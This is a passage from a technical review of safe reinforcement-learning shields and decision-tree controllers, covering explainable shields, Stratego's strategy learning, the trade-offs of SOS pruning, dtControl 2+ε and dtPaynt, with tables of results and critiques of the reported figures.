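Choosing the right physical quantity reduced the strategy's size far more than better merging did, as with the braking distance in the cruise control. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy instead of its height, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, and the algorithm reduced it to 79 boxes.

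### Explaining one situation at a time

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single tree for a shield is usually too large to explain anything. They replace it with three levels of smaller trees and show the user only the parts relevant to the current situation.

The first tree sorts situations into four classes. In a safe situation every action is acceptable, in a critical one only some are, in a dangerous one none are, and in an unsafe one the violation has already happened. For a critical or dangerous situation, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If the user asks why the shield blocks an action, a third tree lists what could happen after that action, even if the agent then acts as safely as it can. In the cruise control, the situation would be critical if both cars were driving at 10 m/s, 30 m apart. The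 second tree would allow braking and holding the speed, and the third would show that Ego hits Front if Ego accelerates and Front brakes.

The authors tested the method on several tasks, including a simulated motorway where the shield keeps the car at least 20 m from others:

| Motorway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
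| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The levels help most where the single tree is large. In the last row, a user who needs both trees has to read about 100 nodes instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the levels don't help. Averages can also mislead, because with two lanes and a variable speed, one of the second trees has 81 nodes and the others are small.

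Rieder and colleagues attribute the size of single trees to shields allowing several actions, but the results for Stratego's controllers do not support this. On Ashok and colleagues' slides, the exact tree for the permissive strategy has 1,017 nodes in the newer cruise control and 543 in the two-room flat, compared with 1,005 and 487 for the learned strategies, which allow only one action in each state. The need to allow several actions does rule out one way of shrinking the tree. A shield is supposed to leave the agent as much freedom as possible, so it cannot discard allowed actions as MaxFreq does.

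Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. Their method also depends on people who know the system, because the short trees use tests the authors supplied, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in the same lane. The first tree for three lanes and a variable speed is large because of special cases in which the car can change lanes and then brake just in time. The authors say one more test written for these cases would shrink the tree drastically.

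## What makes a strategy near-optimal, and what pruning costs

Many strategies keep Ego at least 5 m from Front, and some of them follow Front much more closely than others. Ashok and colleagues compare strategies by a cost D, which assigns a number to every run. For the cruise control, D is the aggregated distance, the gap to Front summed over the run. Stratego looks for the deterministic strategy σ that solves

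minimize E(D) over runs of H periods, subject to σ(γ) ⊆ σ_safe(γ) for every configuration γ.

Here E(D) is the average cost under σ from a given starting configuration, H is a fixed horizon, and σ_safe is the permissive safe strategy.

David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. A job has two steps and must finish within 210 time units. The first step takes up to 100 units, with every duration equally likely. The controller then chooses one of three ways to do the second step:

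| Second step | Average cost | Longest duration | Safe if the first step took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 160 | 140 | 70 |
| medium | 270 | 120 | 90 |
| fast | 380 | 100 | 100 |

Without the deadline, the controller would always choose the slow option, at an average cost of 160. Always choosing the fast option meets the deadline but has a cost of 380. The best safe strategy takes the lowest-cost option that is still safe, which gives an average cost of 0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204. Guaranteeing the deadline therefore adds at least 44 to the average cost, and a poor choice among the safe strategies can add another 176.

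### How Stratego learns

For larger models, Stratego has to estimate costs from simulated runs. David and colleagues published the original method in 2014:

1. Start with a strategy that chooses at random among the safe actions.
2. Simulate many runs and keep only the cheapest.
3. Learn a new strategy from the choices made in those runs.
4. Turn it into a deterministic strategy, estimate its average cost on further runs, and save it if it beats the best one so far.
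5. Repeat from step 2. After several rounds without improvement, return to the random strategy.

The method restarts because it can settle on a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Restarting does not always help, and Larsen writes that the method can get stuck in such local optima and is not guaranteed to converge to the best strategy.

Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, replaced it with two new methods. One is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future cost of each action in each region of the configuration space. Suppose a simulated step starts in region R with action a, costs c and ends in region R′. The algorithm then updates its estimate:

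Q(R, a) ← (1 − 1/n) · Q(R, a) + (1/n) · (c + min_b Q(R′, b)).

The number n is how often this action has occurred in this region, up to a fixed cap, so estimates change quickly at first and more slowly later. The algorithm starts with the whole space as one region. It keeps separate cost statistics for the two halves of possible splits, and splits a region when the statistics for the halves clearly differ. The second method, M-learning, uses the runs to estimate the costs and probabilities of moving between regions, and calculates Q from those estimates.

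Jaeger and colleagues proved that bounds on the optimal cost converge to the true value as the regions shrink, if the horizon is fixed and costs and probabilities vary continuously. The proof assumes exact bounds for each region, but the algorithms work only from samples, and the authors leave open whether the algorithms converge.

The new methods usually did better in the experiments, sometimes by a wide margin. With three bouncing balls to keep in play and 10,000 training runs, the median cost over 50 repetitions was 128 for Q-learning, 250 for M-learning and 9,283 for the older method. On a motorway with three cars, the older method did slightly better, with a median cost of 6 against 8 for Q-learning.

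Ashok and colleagues cite the older work for their learning step, so their results probably come from the older method. They call Stratego's strategies optimal "in the limit", which is hard to reconcile with Larsen's remark, even though Larsen co-wrote the SOS paper. The "guarantee on optimality" in their abstract means only that the exact tree performs as well as the strategy Stratego learned. The method doesn't limit how far that strategy may be from the best one.

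### Two ways to shrink the tree

The pruned route shrinks the tree of the permissive safe strategy before any optimization, using two reductions that can be combined.

The first is a minimum split size k. The tree-learning algorithm splits a node only if it has at least k configurations and they allow different actions. With k = 2 the tree is exact. In the earlier example, both cars drive at 10 m/s and the five configurations have gaps from 10 to 50 m. With k = 4, the algorithm still makes the first split, at 20 m, but the three configurations with larger gaps stay together in one leaf. That leaf keeps only its pure actions, braking and holding the speed. The tree shrinks from five nodes to three, and Ego may no longer accelerate at 50 m.

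If k is too large, a leaf can have no actions left, for instance when one of its configurations permits only braking and another only acceleration. The user then has to choose a smaller k.

The second reduction, safe pruning, works on the finished tree. In each of p rounds, the algorithm examines every node whose children are both leaves. If the leaves share at least one allowed action, it replaces the node and its children with a single leaf that allows only the shared actions. In the paper's example, one leaf allows only deceleration, {dec}, and its sibling allows deceleration or constant speed, {dec, neu}. They merge into {dec}. Safe pruning does not merge siblings that share no action, so it cannot produce an empty leaf.

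In the exact tree for the five configurations, the first round of pruning merges the leaves for 30–40 m and 50 m, so Ego can brake or hold its speed in both. The second round merges this new leaf with the one for small gaps, after which Ego must always brake. Ashok and colleagues write that pruning can continue until the strategy is deterministic, but it can stop earlier. If one leaf allows braking or holding the speed and its sibling allows only acceleration, the two cannot merge, so the first leaf still offers a choice.

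Neither reduction can shrink a deterministic strategy's tree, because sibling leaves in the exact tree never share an action and a mixed leaf would have no pure action.

Stratego has to learn a new strategy after pruning, because the one it learned before may use actions that pruning removed. The new strategy's exact tree does not always shrink when the safe strategy does. In the cruise control without pruning rounds, raising k from 50 to 60 increased the final tree from 2,557 to 2,635 nodes.

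### The trade-off in the cruise control

Ashok and colleagues tried 33 combinations of k and p for the cruise control. These are some of the results, with changes relative to the unpruned tree:

| k | p | Nodes | Aggregated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,929 (−29%) | 3,030 (+15%) |
| 2 | 1 | 1,725 (−36%) | 3,618 (+38%) |
| 90 | 1 | 1,323 (−51%) | 3,741 (+42%) |
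| 10 | 2 | 1,249 (−54%) | 4,210 (+60%) |
| 20 | 2 | 1,131 (−58%) | 14,039 (+434%) |
| 100 | 2 | 877 (−68%) | 14,292 (+444%) |

The SOS paper recommends k = 10 and p = 2 to someone who would accept double the distance in return for a tree less than half the size. In the paper's own results, these settings increase the distance by only 60%, and k = 90 and p = 1 already reduce the tree to less than half its original size with a 42% increase in distance.

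With p = 2, raising k from 10 to 20 removes another 118 nodes but more than triples the distance. If a run lasts 100 seconds, as in Aalborg's model, the average gap grows from about 42 m to 140 m. All nine settings with p = 2 and k of at least 20 give distances between 14,037 and 14,292, so bad luck in training cannot explain the jump. The version without Euler bounds has the same jump at the same setting. Pruning has probably removed an action that Ego needs to catch up with Front. An engineer could not have predicted the jump from the node counts, so each pruned controller needs its own performance test.

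### When the smaller controller does better

In the two-room flat, some pruned controllers have a lower cost than the unpruned one:

| k | p | Nodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 543 | 2,096 |
| 50 | 0 | 497 | 1,989 |
| 250 | 1 | 265 | 2,071 |
| 750 | 1 | 175 | 2,210 |
| 750 | 3 | 77 | 3,286 |

Pruning cannot lower the true minimum cost, because every strategy that remains was available before. If the costs are accurate, Stratego's search of the full space must have missed a strategy whose cost was at least 5% lower than that of the one it found. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that pruning helped by giving Stratego a smaller space to search.

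The improvement could also be noise. The paper gives one value per setting, without repetitions or error bars, and the other values for the flat fluctuate just as much. With p = 0, a larger k only stops the same tree earlier (apart from ties between equally good tests), so the lowest achievable cost cannot fall as k grows. Yet the measured cost falls three times, once by 9%, from 2,563 to 2,333. For the cruise control, the corresponding values rise almost without interruption, so its trade-off is more trustworthy. Jaeger and colleagues' repetitions also suggest that noise could explain the improvement in the flat. On two floor-heating models with 10,000 training runs, the older method's median cost was 5% and 8% above the cost that the best quarter of repetitions achieved. Repeating the two-room experiment with and without pruning would show whether the improvement is real.

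Ashok and colleagues also report some node counts inconsistently, though the differences hardly matter. For the cruise control with k = 80 and p = 0, they give 2,485 nodes in the text and 2,519 in the table. For k = 10 and p = 2, they give 1,247 in the introduction and 1,249 in the table.

A larger mismatch concerns the flat. The unpruned tree should be the exact tree of the learned strategy, which has 487 nodes elsewhere in the paper, but the trade-off table lists 543. A backup slide by Ashok and colleagues gives 543 as the size of the safe strategy's tree and 487 as the size of the optimized one. The other sizes in the table may therefore belong to safe strategies too. They always fall as k or p grows, as they would if Ashok and colleagues had pruned a single tree further each time, whereas the sizes for the cruise control go up and down. If the table does list safe strategies, the final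 controller for k = 250 and p = 1 may not have 265 nodes. The slides do not explain a similar mismatch for the cruise control without Euler bounds, between 2,899 and 2,977 nodes.

### Checking the cost after pruning

SOS guarantees that a pruned controller is safe, but sets no limit on how badly it performs. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, extend dtControl 2.0 so that the user sets the limit in advance. The user supplies a model, an objective and a tolerance ε, and the tool returns a tree T with

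|V(T) − V*| ≤ ε,

where V(T) is the tree's expected result from the initial state and V* is the best possible one.

The tool first uses Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to compute V* and an optimal strategy. It then discards states where the decision does not matter, such as those the strategy never reaches or those where even the worst choices would change the result by less than ε. It learns a tree for the remaining states and prunes it. For each node with two leaves as children, it tries replacing all three with one leaf, chosen by a weighted vote, and uses Storm to compute the exact value of the resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that loses the least value and repeats this until every further step would exceed ε. A vote can pick a bad action for some states. SOS rules this out by allowing only pure actions, while this tool relies on the model checker to limit the resulting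 loss in value.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south. The tree from dtControl 2.0 has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without any loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the edge, then down.

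This tree is easy to remember but more dangerous, because going up risks sliding into obstacles, some of which the robot could avoid by moving right earlier. The objective is the probability of reaching the site without a collision, so the tool can use ε to allow more collisions, here up to one additional failure in 1,000 attempts. If the objective were only to stay safe, ε would be an allowance for unsafe runs. SOS never trades safety for a simpler tree, because it fixes safety first and lets only the cost get worse.

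Kinská and colleagues tested 38 benchmarks and, for each, took the smallest tree from 12 configurations of the tool. With ε = 0.01, 30 trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 had only one. With ε = 0, 15 trees were that small, though numerical problems prevented the tool from handling some models. Many of the largest reductions come from models in which most decisions don't matter. For one protocol that shares a resource among five processes, the tree shrank from 171,373 nodes to one, because every reachable state allows success with probability 1.

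The tool cannot handle the cruise control directly, because it needs a model with finitely many states. Many of its smallest trees also depend on a convention that SOS does not use, in which the system picks an available action at random if a leaf names one that is unavailable in the current state. A car would need to determine at every moment which actions are available. If "available" meant "safe", it would also have to store the safe strategy, which is the table the tree was supposed to replace.

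Safe pruning in the SOS paper can change the controller. Merging {dec} with {dec, neu} removes an allowed action, and Ashok and colleagues say explicitly that the pruned tree is no longer exact. The first round of pruning alone raised the cruise control's aggregated distance by 38%. Kinská and colleagues also misdescribe this method, although Křetínský and Weininger worked on both papers. They write that it could remove nodes only if the tree still represented the controller exactly. The actual difference is that SOS pruning preserves safety without a new check but does not limit the loss in performance, whereas the newer tool limits that loss by checking every candidate.

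### Searching for a small tree directly

Compressing a fixed strategy can miss another that performs equally well and fits in a much smaller tree. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) found a model where the optimal strategy from Storm did not fit in a tree of depth 5, while another optimal strategy fitted in one of depth 2. SOS's pruned route learns a new strategy, but Stratego selects it only for low cost, not for the size of its tree.

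Their tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree up to a given depth. It starts with the set of all such trees and computes the best strategy that can be made by freely combining their choices, even if no single tree represents it. If this strategy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the whole set. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether one tree can represent the strategy. If none can, the tool splits the set in two and repeats the process on each half. In a slippery maze, the optimal strategy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps.

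The search is exact if it finishes, but in most runs it reached the 20-minute limit first. In Kinská and colleagues' comparison, dtPaynt solved only 15 of the 38 benchmarks. It does better when it starts from an existing tree and looks for smaller replacements for its parts. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues used it this way to reduce a dtControl tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, with less than 1% loss in performance.
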